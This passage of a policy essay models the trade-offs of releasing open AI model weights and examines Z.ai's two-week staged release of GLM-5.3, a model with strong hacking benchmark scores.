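|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 12.6 months | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 50% | 50 percentage points |
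| Opportunistic attackers | Extremely long | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

Withholding the model therefore delays defenders more than the adversaries it aims at. Proposition 1 makes a related point about the whole period rather than a single date. It adds up the time each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years at a discount rate ρ:

*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, this comes to 2.09 discounted years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, out of a possible 2.86. Withholding gives adversaries an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years, or a little over two months. At any discount rate, withholding favors whichever group finds substitutes faster.

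### Why this does not settle the argument for release

The table's last row explains why defenders' larger gain isn't enough to justify publication. Opportunistic attackers gain the most from release, because withholding shuts them out almost completely. To judge release at a given date, Commey multiplies each group's gain by the good or harm it does with a unit of capability, φ, and adds the cost of being unable to recall the weights, *I*. Release comes out ahead if:

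φ(defenders) × gain > φ(sophisticated) × gain + φ(opportunistic) × gain + *I*

If a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands, and *I* is left out, the condition at one year becomes 0.50 > 0.39 + φ(opportunistic). Release then does more harm than good if opportunistic attackers cause more than 11% as much harm per unit as defenders prevent. Including *I*, the term for irreversibility, makes the condition harder to meet.

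The order of the first two groups can also change. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λ = 0.2), release gives adversaries about 3.7 times as much new capability as defenders after a year. Adversaries can gain more even when they find substitutes faster, if the AI model is useful enough to them. For example, if λ is 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, and the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, adversaries gain 0.68 and defenders 0.61.

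In Commey's analysis, default safeguards have some value even though a skilled attacker can remove them. Commey's baseline assumption is that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective. Under that assumption, publishing with safeguards is much better than publishing without them. The percentages are guesses, but the reasoning counters the common objection that removable safeguards are pointless.

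Commey's fuller model combines all these effects, and each of the four policies is best for some combination of inputs. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations, safeguarded open weights are best in 43.6% of cases, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

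These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, controlled access rises to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Commey treats the inputs as illustrations rather than estimates and warns against reading the shares as probabilities. Nobody has yet measured how quickly sophisticated attackers or defenders find substitutes, so supporters and opponents of open release can each pick rates that support their position.

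### What the model assumes

The assumption that the rates stay constant over time affects the result more than some of the other simplifications. It makes an adversary as likely to find a substitute in the first month as in the tenth. That fits theft reasonably well but fits rival models less well, since a developer six months behind probably won't match a new model in its first week and may well do so within the year.

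Commey also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, apart from any effect of the developer's own release. But another developer's release can supply both groups at once. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, American hospitals and foreign spies could download it on the same day. If published foreign models are the main substitute, the rates at which the two groups find substitutes are likely to be closer than Commey's baseline suggests, and withholding an American model would do less to favour adversaries over defenders.

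The baseline also assumes that everyone can use an AI model as soon as it is published. Few volunteers have the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3, but a state agency can easily afford them. When Commey added delays between publication and effective use, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. It seems doubtful that defenders would be faster with the largest open models.

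The model also treats access as all or nothing, so it can't represent a substitute that is good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. Many real substitutes fit that description, as GLM-5.3 roughly does in Z.ai's own tests.

### The chance that a defender-first window works

A defender-first window helps only if the chosen defenders finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, Proposition 5 gives the chance of this:

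*P* = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the sophisticated adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders beat adversaries if the window never closes. The second part lowers that chance to account for the window closing.

If defenders need three months on average, μ is 4 a year. With λ at 0.95 and a window of six months:

*P* = 4/4.95 × (1 − e^(−4.95 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.808 × 0.916 ≈ 0.74

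The same formula gives these chances for other windows and other defenders:

| Average time defenders need | Two-week window | Six-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 36% | 93% | 93% |
| Three months | 14% | 74% | 80% |
| One year | 4% | 32% | 44% |

Extending a window that is already long enough does little for quick defenders. If they take three months on average to deploy, extending the window from six months to a year raises its success rate by only six percentage points. Cutting their average deployment time to one month raises the success rate of a six-month window by 19 points. Funding patching and testing may therefore help more than a longer wait.

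The constant rate probably makes these figures too low for a model at the frontier. If adversaries had no substitute for exactly six months and then got one, a six-month window would succeed 86% of the time for defenders who need three months on average, and a longer window would not help. But Commey leaves out patches that don't work and defenders who leak the AI model, both of which would lower the chance of success.

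The formula also describes a single representative deployment. The chance that every organisation is ready can be lower than the 74% chance for one, and an attacker needs to find only one that isn't ready. Success for society depends on which defenders get early access and how many others rely on their work. Linux kernel maintainers, for example, can protect millions of machines with one fix if the owners install it.

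### GLM-5.3: when the weights came out

Z.ai tried a short version of such a window with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, releasing the weights two weeks after the hosted version. Accounts of the release date differ because of this gap. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives 14 August, when Z.ai made the model available through its coding products and API. The weights were not yet on Hugging Face or the Chinese hosting site ModelScope on 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai announced their publication on the evening of 28 August, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported the next day.

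Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen the model's security controls, because the model is skilled at hacking. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score but well below the 78.0% of Anthropic's Fable 5. The card's figures for GLM-5.2 and K3 closely match those from UK AISI and CAISI, which is some reason to trust the new score. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Fable 5.

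According to the model card, every gain came from further training of the same base model that GLM-5.2 uses. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another well-funded group might have trained similar hacking skill into them without waiting for Z.ai. Under the framework that Z.ai later co-wrote, developers should judge a model by what such a group could get out of it. By that standard, GLM-5.2's own score understated its danger.

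### What Z.ai did with the two weeks

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Paying customers could also use the hosted model from the first day, so the partners' access was not exclusive. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* suggests that the partners still had better access than the public, because Z.ai reserved the sensitive exploit features for them and had the public version refuse malicious requests.

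Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their software before it published the weights, as Ding and Anderson report. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. According to My Big Plunge, Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 of them by the launch and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the affected projects. It also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model.

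This was an improvement on the previous release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's weights came out. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. (Wagner also commented on a draft of the framework, which uses GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.)

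OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the companies' models that are most capable of exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent arrangement with Z.ai's temporary guardrails. Commey calls the American companies' approach controlled access and Z.ai's a defender-first window. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model afterwards.

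Its licence has one lasting condition. IT之家 reports that companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 to others as a hosted service. This would cover the largest cloud companies, which already have good reasons to screen their customers. It would do nothing about a criminal group that runs the model on its own machines. (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the licence as MIT, which would contain no such condition, but IT之家 attributes its account to Li Zixuan, a Z.ai manager.)

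### Was two weeks long enough?

By Commey's formula, defenders who need three months on average would have had a 14% chance of finishing within two weeks. That chance would barely change if adversaries had no chance of finding a substitute, because the window was so short. Defenders would have had an even chance if they needed about 20 days on average.

The calculation is a little unfair to Z.ai, which had found some of the flaws before 14 August and may have given the affected projects more than two weeks' warning. A maintainer who receives a precise report can also fix a flaw much faster than a hospital can learn to use a new AI model. Still, volunteers run many open-source projects, and a fix doesn't protect users until they install it. More than 2,000 reports were still secret at the launch, so it is unlikely that most users were protected by 28 August.

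Publishing the weights then gave attackers a tool for finding the same flaws. Keeping a vulnerability secret offers little protection once anyone can run the model that found it, although an attacker would still have to look in the right place and pay for the computing.

Z.ai also decided how long the two-week period lasted, since no outside body could have made it wait. It announced roughly when it would publish before it had finished the additional tests, and it kept to that timetable. Perhaps the tests found nothing that called for a longer delay, but a developer that has promised its customers a date will find it harder to act on a bad result.

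Commey recommends ending a defender-first window when milestones are met, such as tested patches and the number of systems they protect, rather than on a fixed date. Z.ai could have promised to publish the weights once, say, 80% of the affected projects had released fixes for their most serious flaws. Some maintainers never respond, so this rule would also need a final date after which the developer could publish anyway. Outsiders could then see how much protection the delay had provided.
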